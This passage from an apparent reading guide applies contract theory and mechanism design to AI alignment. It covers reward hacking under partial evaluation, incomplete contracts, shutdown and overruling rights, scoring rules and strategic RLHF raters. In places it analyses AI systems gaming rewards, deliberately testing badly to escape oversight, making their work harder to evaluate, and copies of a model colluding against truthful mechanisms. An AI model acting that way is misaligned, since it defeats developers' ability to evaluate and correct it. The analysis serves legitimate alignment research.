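Suppose instead that training generalises, so that half of the reward for measured quality carries over to unmeasured quality. The unmeasured weight becomes (1 − λ) + λ/2. With a gap of 0.5, effort divides into 0.64 and 0.36, and the loss falls from 5% to 1%. With a gap of 0.9, it falls from 23% to 4%. If the reward carries over fully, the loss disappears. How rewarded habits spread to unrewarded behaviour is an empirical question, and the axioms do not answer it. (Bad habits can also spread, which would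 make the loss larger.)

The proof also needs r to be greater than zero. With no reward, every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the proportions stay right and the agent reaches the first best. This corresponds to the teacher's fixed salary. It works in this model because the agent always uses its whole budget and already has the developer's preferences in the right proportions. A real developer uses rewards largely to instil those preferences and the ability to act on them, so the model leaves out the main reason for training.

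Wang and Huang also argue that adding tools makes reward hacking worse without limit. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of the pairs interact, 10 tools give 19 dimensions and 100 tools give 1,090. An evaluator that checks one dimension per tool covers 53% of the dimensions with 10 tools and 9% with 100. This is a good reason to expect gaps in the evaluation of AI agents.

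The step from lower coverage to greater loss fails, however. Wang and Huang justify it by citing their main proposition, which does not show that loss rises as coverage falls. Extending the worked case to many equally valuable dimensions gives these losses:

| Share of dimensions measured | Loss with a gap of 0.5 | Loss with a gap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 5% | 23% |
| 1/10 | 3.5% | 42% |
| 1/100 | 0.5% | 23% |
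| 1/1,000 | under 0.1% | 4% |

An evaluation that covers almost nothing causes little distortion, as long as the rewards do not grow to compensate for the narrow coverage. The model's own preferences then guide nearly all its effort, and the formula keeps those preferences in proportion.

Their distortion index also needs a correction. It divides the model's weight on each dimension by the true weight, and they claim that a measured dimension gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. But in the two-dimension case with a gap of 0.5, lowering the reward weight to 0.8 gives the measured dimension an index of 0.9 and 76% of the effort, when it should get half. Whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Anyone who computes the index before deployment, as they suggest, should therefore compare it across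 dimensions instead of with 1.

One objection to the whole argument is that a single overall score can reflect every dimension. Wang and Huang reply that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback. But the developer's objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, so a score with the same weights would produce no distortion in their model. In practice, it is hard to get the weights right, especially for qualities that raters fail to notice.

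The paper reports no experiments, but it makes a testable prediction that the same base model, given more tools, should get worse on dimensions the evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang also conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will spend effort making its work harder to evaluate, though they state clearly that they have not proved this. Such behavior would be more dangerous than neglecting unmeasured work, because a better evaluator might not fix it.

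### Losses without a floor

An earlier model, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), permits much larger losses. In it, a robot optimises some of the attributes a person cares about and gives no weight to the others. Improving one attribute uses resources that could have supported another. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

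In one of their examples, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The person values the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The sum is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If none can fall below zero, a system that maximizes only ad revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7 of each and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.

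If the omitted attributes can become very negative, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a necessary and sufficient condition for this, which is roughly that no feasible gain in some attributes can keep compensating for ever larger losses in others. Their remedies are to penalise side effects, so that omitted attributes stay where they are, or to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. Revision treats the objective as a contract that the parties expect to rewrite.

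### Two kinds of gap in a contract

An incomplete contract leaves out what should happen in some situations that matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

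Some gaps exist because nobody foresaw the situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system circled the same targets indefinitely without finishing the race. Other gaps exist because no court can verify the relevant fact, as with the hard-to-maintain code in the earlier example.

The contract should settle who decides what to do when an unforeseen situation arises. For a fact that both parties know, the contract can instead try to get them to report it. Alignment papers often use "incomplete" for both cases, so it helps to check which one an argument depends on.

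AI agents also write incomplete contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studied language-model agents negotiating agreements in simulated environments. The agents reached mutually beneficial contracts when there was little randomness but struggled when outcomes were very uncertain. They also failed to add clauses for different contingencies unless prompted to, even though such clauses could have improved the contracts.

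### Who decides when the contract runs out

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) based a theory of ownership on such gaps. In their theory, the owner of an asset has the residual control rights, the authority to decide anything about the asset that the contract leaves open. This authority affects later bargaining, and therefore how much each party invests beforehand.

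Suppose a vendor can spend 3 on adapting a coding agent to a customer's systems, which makes the agent worth 5 more to the customer. No court can judge the adaptation, so the contract cannot require it. Once the vendor has spent the money, the two bargain over the 5. If the customer owns the adapted agent and they split the gain equally, the vendor gets 2.5, which is less than the 3 it spent. The vendor foresees this and doesn't make the investment, which economists call the hold-up problem.

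If the vendor owns the agent and could sell it elsewhere for 4, it expects to get that 4 plus half of the remaining 1, or 4.5, so it makes the investment. But the customer now has less reason to make its own investments, such as organising its data. Ownership should therefore go to the party whose unverifiable investments matter more.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) applies this theory to people who let an AI agent act through their accounts on a platform. The user holds the account, but the platform can decide how the agent may operate it and so controls much of the account's value. The paper compares platform control, user control and a system of certified delegation.

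For alignment, the obvious control rights are the powers to overrule, retrain and shut down a system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an agent that expects to be overruled has less reason to gather information. The principal can sometimes do better by staying uninformed, because it then has no basis for interfering. Staying uninformed may work for managers, but it is risky for AI developers, who keep control mainly to prevent disasters that the model does not consider.

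### Message games

Control rights matter only if a contract can't achieve the same outcome. Laffont and Martimort show how a contract often can when both parties know the relevant facts.

In the earlier example, the principal values q units at 10q − q²/2 and the agent's cost per unit is 2 or 4. The first best is 8 units for a payment of 16 when the cost is 2, and 6 units for a payment of 24 when it is 4. This time both parties learn the cost, but the court never does.

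Suppose each party reports the cost to the court, which enforces the matching trade if they agree and cancels it if they disagree. Truth-telling is an equilibrium, because a party that lies alone gains nothing. But when the cost is 2, it is also an equilibrium for both to report 4. The agent then earns 12, and the principal gets 18 instead of the 32 it would get if both told the truth. If the principal alone reports 2, the court cancels the trade and the principal gets nothing.

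Better terms for disagreements remove the bad equilibrium:

| | Principal reports 2 | Principal reports 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports 2 | 8 units for 16 | 8 units for 30 |
| Agent reports 4 | 1 unit for 1 | 6 units for 24 |

An agent with a cost of 2 now does best to report 2, whatever the principal reports. It gets 0 instead of −1 if the principal reports 2, and 14 instead of 12 if the principal reports 4. An agent with a cost of 4 does best to report 4. The principal also does best to report truthfully. The parties reach the first best and the agent gets no rent. When only the agent knew its cost, the principal had to give up a rent of 8 and order too little from the high-cost agent.

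Economists call this Nash implementation, and it cannot produce every outcome. For an outcome to be the only equilibrium in one situation but not in another, some alternative must become more attractive to one of the parties when the situation changes.

Subgame-perfect implementation handles some of the remaining cases by having the parties move in turn. The agent announces the situation, the principal can challenge the announcement, and a challenged agent chooses between two further outcomes, which the designer picks so that the agent's choice reveals the truth. Laffont and Martimort admit that this requires the parties to be highly rational. A principal who sees a false announcement knows that the agent has already made a mistake, but must trust it to choose correctly on its next move.

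Both kinds of game also need a court that can credibly enforce the punishments, which is demanding. If both parties know the cost is 2 and the rules call for a trade of one unit, they would both gain by ignoring the rules and renegotiating. Collusion can also defeat these games when there are more than two parties.

The games above also require a list of possible situations, so they handle unverifiable facts better than unforeseen ones. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole replied in 1999 that parties need not describe the situations in advance if they can foresee their possible payoffs. This is of little help to an AI developer, which may not foresee how bad the outcome could be.

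In most alignment problems the developer cannot see the relevant fact, so its position is closer to the court's in these games than to the principal's. If two AI systems have both read a codebase too large for any person to check, the developer can ask each for a report and set rewards for agreement and disagreement. The theory is then a useful starting point, provided that the two systems don't collude.

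### The parallel with alignment

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield were the first to describe the parallel between incomplete contracts and AI alignment. They argue that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Designers cannot think of everything, specifying details costs money, and current training methods cannot teach some goals, just as courts cannot verify some facts. Designers may also leave gaps deliberately because they expect to learn more and revise the reward later.

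The multi-task result can be applied to self-driving cars. A developer can easily reward a car for arriving quickly but not for helping traffic to flow, so the developer may do better by weakening the reward for speed.

Their most original argument comes from law. Suppose a robot gets a reward for every box it carries across a room, and a vase is in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because the reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker on the same terms would walk around it, because courts, employers and social norms add implied terms to the worker's contract, including a penalty for breaking things. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult such outside norms. They don't recommend building in a fixed set of norms, since breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies.

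That conjecture has held up fairly well. Language models learn a lot about human norms from text, and most would recognise the problem with the vase. But a system that knows a norm may still not follow it, and the worker has the added incentive of expecting to pay for a breakage.

The paper contains no theorems. The organiser of a reading group on mechanism design for AI safety paired it with Hadfield-Menell's much longer dissertation, and later wrote that the paper had added little and would have been better left out. That seems fair for readers of the dissertation. Someone with only an hour will get more from the short paper, particularly its legal half. Seven years after the paper appeared, *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) still described the implications for language models as underexplored.

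### Which chapters repay the time

| Topic | Best reading | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task incentives | Holmstrom and Milgrom, introduction and section 2, then Bolton and Dewatripont, section 6.2 | The rest of Bolton and Dewatripont's chapter 6, which mostly concerns hidden information |
| Two tasks, worked slowly | Laffont and Martimort, draft sections 5.3.1, 5.3.2 and 5.3.5 | The long case analysis for a risk-averse agent |
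| Control rights | Bolton and Dewatripont, section 11.1, or Salanié, chapter 7 | The corporate finance in chapter 11 |
| Message games | Laffont and Martimort, draft sections 6.1 to 6.4 and 6.7 | Section 6.5, unless a paper requires it |
| The dispute over incomplete contracts | Bolton and Dewatripont, chapter 12 | Chapter 13, which is about markets |

The multi-task material is the most useful for an alignment researcher, and the original article is the best place to start. Its introduction explains fixed wages, job design and restrictions on outside activities in five pages, without mathematics. Section 6.2 of Bolton and Dewatripont then teaches the model. That section is also worth reading for anyone working on debate, because it covers advocacy, where a principal pays two agents to argue opposite sides instead of asking one for a balanced report.

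Laffont and Martimort are less helpful here than on the one-task model. Their section spends many pages on which constraints bind, and both tasks are measurable until near the end. The draft also has a misprint in equation 5.134, which matters if you check the algebra. As printed, the equation gives the agent the same utility for succeeding at the first task alone as for succeeding at both. The final fraction should be −π²₁/Δπ², where the superscript 2 refers to the second task.

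Their chapter on nonverifiability is much better. It is only 24 pages long, builds up from a two-by-two table, and explains a subject that alignment papers rarely mention. Readers can leave control rights until they need them for a paper, and Salanié's chapter is then enough for most purposes. Chapter 12 of Bolton and Dewatripont is for researchers who want to know whether incomplete contracts need their own theory, a question economists have not settled.

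## Hidden information: screening, truthful mechanisms and scoring rules

In the message games above, both parties knew the agent's cost, so each could contradict the other's report. When only the agent knows its cost, the principal has no second report to check the agent's against, and has to give the agent a reason to report it truthfully. The same problem arises when a group votes, when raters grade a model's answers, and when a forecaster states a probability.

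### A menu for two types

Suppose a principal values q units of output at 4√q, so one more unit is worth 2/√q. The agent's cost per unit is 1 or 2 with equal probability. With full information, the principal would order 4 units from the cheap agent and 1 from the costly one, and pay each exactly its cost. The principal's profit would be 4 or 2, which averages 3.

If the principal cannot observe the cost and offers those two contracts as a menu, the cheap agent picks the one meant for the other agent, because it earns a profit of 1 by collecting 2 for a unit that costs it 1. To get 4 units from the cheap agent, the principal has to give it the same profit by paying 5 instead of 4. This lowers the principal's average profit to 2.5.

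As in the earlier two-type example, the principal can do better by ordering less from the costly agent. Each unit in the costly agent's contract costs the principal 2 if the agent is costly and 1 in rent if the agent is cheap. The two cases are equally likely, so the principal should act as if each unit cost 3. Setting 2/√q = 3 gives q = 4/9.

| | Cheap agent | Costly agent | Cheap agent's rent | Average profit |
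|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 4 units for 4 | 1 unit for 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Hidden cost, same outputs | 4 units for 5 | 1 unit for 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Hidden cost, best menu | 4 units for 4.44 | 0.44 units for 0.89 | 0.44 | 2.67 |

Only the costly agent's output changes, because only that output affects anyone's rent. Cutting it from 1 unit to 0.9 loses about 0.005 of value when the agent is costly and saves 0.1 of rent when the agent is cheap. Cutting the cheap agent's output would lose value and save no rent, because the costly agent already has no reason to pose as a cheap one. If it did, it would get 4.44 for work that costs it 8.

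The principal distorts the high-cost agent's contract more when low-cost agents are more common. If three quarters of agents are low-cost, the high-cost agent's output falls to 0.16. Laffont and Martimort show that the principal may drop the high-cost type entirely. In the earlier example with a value of 10q − q²/2 and costs of 2 and 4, this happens once three quarters of agents are low-cost.

The model applies fairly directly to capability testing. A developer that relaxes oversight for AI models that test as weak gives capable ones a reason to test badly. By the logic above, the developer should relax oversight less than would be ideal for truly weak models, and accept the inefficiency of overseeing them too strictly.

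### Timing, and types that a menu cannot separate

The rent depends on when the parties sign. If the agent signs before it learns its cost, the principal can charge it 3 up front and then pay it the full 4√q, so the agent produces the first-best output whatever its cost turns out to be. The agent ends up with 1 if its cost is low and −1 if its cost is high, or zero on average, and the principal keeps 3. As with hidden action, this works only if the agent doesn't mind risk and can afford the loss.

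Adding the two truth-telling conditions shows that no menu can get more output from the high-cost agent than from the low-cost one. This is a problem when the high-cost agent does better work, because the principal may then want more output from it. Suppose the low-cost agent is a hasty model whose output is worth 4√q, and the high-cost agent is a careful model whose output is worth 16√q. The first best is 4 units from the hasty model and 16 from the careful one. The principal's best menu has just one contract, 6.25 units for a payment of 12.5, so the principal never learns which model it has. Laffont and Martimort cover this case, called non-responsiveness, in two pages that many courses skip but that are useful for researchers who want to separate careful systems from careless ones.

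### What the revelation principle promises

The menus above have one contract per type, which raises the question of whether a cleverer procedure, with more options or several rounds of messages, could do better. The revelation principle rules this out. The earlier proof replaced any mechanism with one that asks for the agent's type and sends the best message on its behalf. In symbols, let q(θ) and t(θ) be the quantity and payment that follow from the message an agent with cost θ likes best. That agent could have sent the message of type θ′ instead and chose not to, so

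t(θ) − θq(θ) ≥ t(θ′) − θq(θ′),

which is the condition for truthful reporting.

The principle guarantees less than alignment papers sometimes suggest. *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes incentive compatibility as a "free lunch", but it is free only compared with other mechanisms that face the same hidden information. Compared with full information, honesty costs the principal a third of a unit of profit in the example above. Two thirds of that loss goes to the agent as rent, and the rest is wasted.

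The proof also assumes that the principal keeps its word. Once an agent has reported a high cost, both sides would gain by raising its output from 4/9 back to 1. A low-cost agent that expects this will claim a high cost, since being paid 2 to make 1 unit leaves it with more than the contract for reporting honestly does. A developer that asks a model what it can do and then retrains it based on the answer is in a similar position.

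With several agents, a truthful mechanism may also have equilibria in which the agents lie. The agents must also be able to report their types. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an AI agent's type could be its network's parameters or some indicator of its goal, but a system can hardly report a goal that neither it nor anyone else can describe.

### Choosing for a group when members can pay

Suppose three teams share an AI system and have to agree on one of three settings. Each team knows only what each setting is worth to itself:

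| | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Team 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Team 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 7 | 10 | 9 |

B is best for the group but is no team's favourite. If the teams state their values and the option with the highest total wins, each team has a reason to exaggerate.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule picks the setting with the highest reported total and charges each team for the loss it causes the others. Without team 1, the other two would choose C and get a total of 9 instead of the 7 they get from B, so team 1 pays 2. Without team 2, the others would choose A and get 7 instead of 6, so team 2 pays 1. Team 3 doesn't change the outcome and pays nothing. After payments, the teams keep 1, 3 and 3.

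Lying doesn't help. If team 1 claims that A is worth 10 to it, A wins, but team 1 pays 9 − 1 = 8 for something worth 6 to it. If team 3 claims that C is worth 6 to it, C wins and team 3 pays 2, which leaves it with 2 instead of the 3 it would get by reporting truthfully.

In general, a team's payoff under the VCG rule is its own value plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that depends only on the others' reports. The team can't affect that amount, so it wants the rule to maximise the sum of the other two terms, which the rule does when the team reports truthfully. This holds whatever the others report, so no team has to guess what they will do. When the rule allocates a single item, it becomes the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

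The rule has two weaknesses that matter for AI systems. The 3 collected in payments has to leave the group, because refunds that depended on the reports could give the teams a new reason to lie. Teams can also easily defeat the rule by colluding. If teams 2 and 3 both claim that C is worth 20, C wins, and neither pays anything because neither changes the outcome alone. They get 5 and 4 instead of 3 each, while team 1 gets nothing. Anyone who proposes a VCG rule for several copies of the same model should explain what would stop the copies from colluding.

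### Choosing for a group without payments

Many groups can't use payments, which sharply limits the mechanisms available to them. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one of the three theorems at the centre of Börgers's book, applies when at least three alternatives can win and people may rank them in any order. Under those conditions, dictatorship is the only rule that never lets anyone gain by misreporting.

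The theorem is relevant to training on human ratings because this training combines rankings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when the reward model has no information about how raters differ, training implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each answer a point for every rival ranked below it. Raters can then gain by misreporting their preferences.

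An example with three raters and four answers shows how:

| | First (3 points) | Second (2) | Third (1) | Last (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Rater 2 | B | A | C | D |
| Rater 3 | C | B | A | D |

B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If rater 1 reports A, D, C, B instead, A still has 6 points but B and C have 5 each, so A wins. Rater 1 gets its favourite answer by ranking B last and putting D, which nobody likes, second.

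The theorem no longer applies if one of its assumptions is relaxed. One option is to allow payments, as VCG does. Another is to restrict the preferences people can have. If each rater has an ideal level of caution on a scale and prefers levels closer to it, no rater can gain by misreporting their ideal when the rule picks the median report. With ideals of 2, 3 and 9, the median is 3, and it stays 3 if the rater who wants 9 says 10. If the rule were the average, saying 10 would move the result closer to 9.

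The impossibility result also doesn't apply to choices between two alternatives, since under majority voting nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Following the preference of a randomly drawn rater also gives raters no reason to misreport, though it can be unfair to people who care a great deal. If nine raters slightly prefer an answer that badly harms the tenth, this rule picks that answer nine times out of ten.

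### Strategic raters in preference-based training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who misreport to steer the final model. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the developer wants to maximise the raters' average reward. The paper shows that two existing methods designed for diverse raters can be manipulated. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that no rater values.

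Their main negative result is that, with k raters, any method fully safe from manipulation can, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average reward. The proof treats training as a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which any deterministic voting rule that has three or more possible outcomes and is safe from manipulation must be a dictatorship. Suppose each of ten raters has a favourite answer worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the rest, and a compromise answer is worth 0.9 to everyone. A dictator would pick their own favourite, for an average reward of 0.1, while the compromise would average 0.9.

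Kleine Buening and colleagues then relax the requirement. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median of each weight across raters, and chooses the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions about the remaining uncertainty. A rater can still gain a little by lying, but that gain shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater. The method doesn't use payments, which they think are often impractical.

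The guarantee requires the strong extra assumption that the developer can vary each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others. One part of the bound on lost welfare falls as raters are added, but another rises in proportion to the number of raters. To keep the second part constant while doubling the number of raters, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each rater.

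Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They also assume that people's utilities are weighted sums of features, but they judge a model by how it settles many separate choices between two answers. Under this approach, a rule that settles each choice by a vote is safe from manipulation. Ordinary RLHF has the same effect on people's welfare as such a rule if raters always choose the answer they prefer and the training questions match those in deployment.

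The two papers' results are compatible because they model different settings. Kleine Buening and colleagues allow a choice among many answers, where Gibbard–Satterthwaite applies, and analyse methods that use the strength of each rater's preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare two answers at a time and, in this result, count only which one each rater prefers, so raters can't exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. Their result also assumes that raters never choose at random. Under the usual noisy model, a rater with a mild preference picks the preferred answer perhaps 60% of the time, and could gain influence by picking it every time.

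Wojtowicz and colleagues tested several rules on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. Choosing a rater at random lost only a limited part of the best possible welfare, though in theory it can lose nearly all of it. But on the language-model data, which came from 2,387 people, ordinary RLHF, choosing a rater at random and maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than a model that chose at random. Setting a minimum welfare for everyone prevents this but lowers average welfare.

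Neither paper measures how often real raters misreport. A contractor paid by the hour probably has little stake in the final model, and carelessness may be a bigger problem than strategic misreporting. Users whose ratings shape a product they depend on, or AI graders with goals of their own, have more reason to misreport strategically. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting each rater's weight over time to discourage misreporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists payment schemes for the same purpose, including some that work without a correct answer to check against.

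### Paying for honest probabilities

Sometimes the hidden information is a belief. A scoring rule rewards a forecaster based on the reported probability and the outcome. The rule is proper if an honest report gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one.

Some reasonable-looking rules are improper. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a probability of 0.7 and reports a probability r. It earns r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. Its expected score is 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest when it reports 1, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

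The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, corrects this. The forecaster earns twice the probability it gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities it gave. For the same forecaster:

| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
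| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

For any true belief p, the expected score is p² + (1 − p)² − 2(r − p)². The report r appears only in the last term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so the rule is strictly proper. The cross-entropy loss used in machine learning is another proper rule, the logarithmic scoring rule, with the sign reversed.

Scoring rules and screening menus have the same structure. Each contract's payoff is a straight line in the agent's cost, and each report's expected payoff is a straight line in the forecaster's belief. In both cases, the payoffs from the best choices form a convex curve, and the tangent lines of any convex curve define a truthful rule. For the quadratic rule, the curve is p² + (1 − p)². *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) derives results for both fields from one theorem of this kind.

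A risk-averse forecaster may misreport its belief under the quadratic rule. If the forecaster above gets 1 plus its score in money, and its utility is the square root of money, it will report about 0.65 instead of 0.7, because a more moderate report makes its pay less uncertain. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes a known remedy for a principal who knows the utility function, which is to adjust the payments so that the score is in units of utility. In this example, the principal would pay the square of 1 plus the score.

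### Forecasts that change the decision

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. This assumption fails when principals use it to make a decision, which is usually why they ask for forecasts.

Suppose a company can either overhaul a system or patch it. The overhaul is worth 10 if it works and nothing if it fails, and a consultant knows that it works with probability 0.6. The patch is certain to be worth 2. The company asks the consultant to recommend an option and forecast whether it will work, and pays the consultant by the quadratic rule. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 for the overhaul and 1 for the patch. The consultant therefore recommends the patch and forecasts honestly, and the company gets 2 instead of the 6 it could expect from the overhaul.

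In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out which payment rules avoid this. They prove that a rule that keeps the recommendation honest, whatever the expert believes, can strictly reward honesty about only the recommended option's expected value to the principal. Rewarding accuracy about anything else would encourage the expert to recommend options that are easy to predict.

All the rules that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. For example, let the consultant report an expected value m and earn my − m²/2, where y is the value the company actually gets. This is like buying m shares at a rising price, with the last one costing m. The consultant buys until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth, and so reveals the expected value. For the overhaul, it reports 6 and expects to earn 18. For the patch, it reports 2 and expects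 2, so it recommends the overhaul. (The company can scale the payments down.)

The restriction to expected value is a serious limitation for AI safety. A developer may want to know the probability of a disaster, but such a rule gives the system no incentive to report that probability accurately. The developer could count a disaster as a very large loss, but would still learn only the expected value. The rule also gives the system a stake in whatever the developer measures as value, so a badly chosen measure causes the same problems as a badly chosen reward.

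In a comment on Hudson's (2022) *Announcing*, an invitation to a reading group on mechanism design for AI safety, Oesterheld points out that even a system that only answers questions affects the world if people read its answers. Rewarding such a system for accuracy therefore gives it an incentive to make the world more predictable.

Later work offers several ways around the restriction, each with a price:

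- **Choosing at random.** Only the chosen option produces a result, so the forecasts for the others go untested. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* shows that to get honest forecasts for all of them, the principal must give every option some chance of being chosen, including those it thinks are bad.
- **Competing forecasters.** Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, has several agents compete for a fixed total reward. If each of two agents earns its own score minus its rival's, an easy option raises both scores and benefits neither. An agent that knew more than its rival about one option would presumably still favour it.
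- **A small bonus for accuracy.** Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, pay the expert the principal's utility plus a proper score too small to change the recommendation. The principal needs to know that the options differ by at least some minimum amount.

The example shows why that minimum matters. If the consultant earns the company's value plus the quadratic score, it expects 6.52 from the overhaul and 3 from the patch, so it recommends the overhaul and honestly reports 0.6. But if the overhaul had a 0.21 chance of working, it would be worth 2.1 to the company, slightly more than the patch. The consultant would then expect 2.77 from the overhaul and 3 from the patch, so it would wrongly recommend the patch.

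A forecast can also change the outcome without any decision by the principal. Suppose that if a forecaster publishes a probability r of a bank run, frightened customers make the true probability 0.2 + 0.6r. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, but under the quadratic rule its expected score is 0.5, the lowest of any forecast. A forecast of 1 makes the true probability 0.8 and has an expected score of 0.6. A forecast of 0 has the same expected score, because it makes the true probability 0.2. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows more generally that when predictions influence outcomes, the report with the best expected score usually doesn't match what the forecaster believes.

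### Which chapters to read, and which to skip

None of the four textbooks has a chapter on scoring rules. Laffont and Martimort give them one sentence in their history, crediting three researchers who looked for payment formulas that would make forecasters honest. The first three sections of Oesterheld and Conitzer are a better introduction and cover the quadratic rule and its failure in five pages. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery (2007), is the standard reference for the theory, and its second section contains the theorem about convex curves. Wu's (2025) dissertation, *Trustworthy AI*, applies scoring rules to calibration, robustness and collaboration between AI systems and human decision-makers.

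For the other topics, the textbooks serve well:

| Topic | Best reading | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Two-type screening | Laffont and Martimort, draft sections 2.2 to 2.7 | Bolton and Dewatripont, section 2.1, or the start of Salanié's chapter 2 |
| Revelation principle, one agent | Laffont and Martimort, draft section 2.10 | Salanié, chapter 2 |
| Truthful mechanisms with payments | Börgers, chapter 4, then chapter 7 | Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, chapter 23 |
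| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Börgers, chapter 8 | Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, chapter 23 |

Laffont and Martimort cover the two-type model in only about 14 pages, with diagrams that show why a low-cost producer would want the contract meant for a high-cost one. The other two books on contracts present the same model with a seller and two kinds of buyer. The keen buyer corresponds to the low-cost producer, and the seller offers the less keen buyer too little. Readers who switch between the books can expect several signs in the equations to flip.

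Draft sections 2.11.2, on types that no menu can separate, and 2.12.1, on signing before the agent learns its type, are also worth reading and add five pages. The applications at the end of the chapter can wait, as can most of Laffont and Martimort's chapter 3, except section 3.7 on audits. Section 3.4 is for readers modelling agents that have different alternatives to accepting the contract. These differences can weaken or even reverse an agent's reason to lie.

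Börgers is the only one of the four who covers many-agent mechanisms at length. Someone who has worked through the two-type model can skim chapter 2 and read chapter 4, where the examples need few technical tools. Chapter 8 covers mechanisms without payments, so it is the most relevant to human ratings. Chapters 5 to 7 are for people who intend to prove results. Chapter 10, on robustness, is easier to understand after those chapters.

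Most alignment researchers can skip revenue-maximising auctions, which take up much of Börgers's chapter 3, Bolton and Dewatripont's chapter 7 and part of Salanié's chapter 3. A developer who wants honest reports from AI systems is rarely trying to extract the most money from them. The second-price auction is an exception, because it is the simplest truthful mechanism and takes a page to learn. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem on trade between a buyer and a seller can also wait, unless the research concerns AI agents that bargain with each other. Salanié's pages on collusion, in the same chapter as the auctions, are still worth reading, since the VCG example shows how easily two agents can defeat a truthful rule.

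## Contracts that are robust or learned from data

The calculations so far assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take, what each one costs the agent and how likely it is to produce each result. A developer rarely knows all this about an AI system. Some researchers look for contracts that do well whatever the truth is, and others study how to learn a good contract from data. Both groups favour the linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward.

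### Why exact contracts break

In the three-action example, the best contract pays 3 after a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the agent indifferent between ordinary and careful work. That indifference depends on careful work producing a 7 with probability 5/6, or about 0.83. If the true probability is 0.82, the agent gets 0.5 from ordinary work and 0.46 from careful work, so it does ordinary work. An error of about one percentage point therefore reduces the principal's expected profit from 3.5 to 2.5.

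Optimal contracts can pay less for a better result, as in Stole's example. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives another case, with four actions and possible rewards of 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The optimal contract pays about 3.93 after a reward of 5, 2.04 after 5.1 and nothing after 5.2. A reward of 5.2 can come only from a costlier action that the principal does not want.

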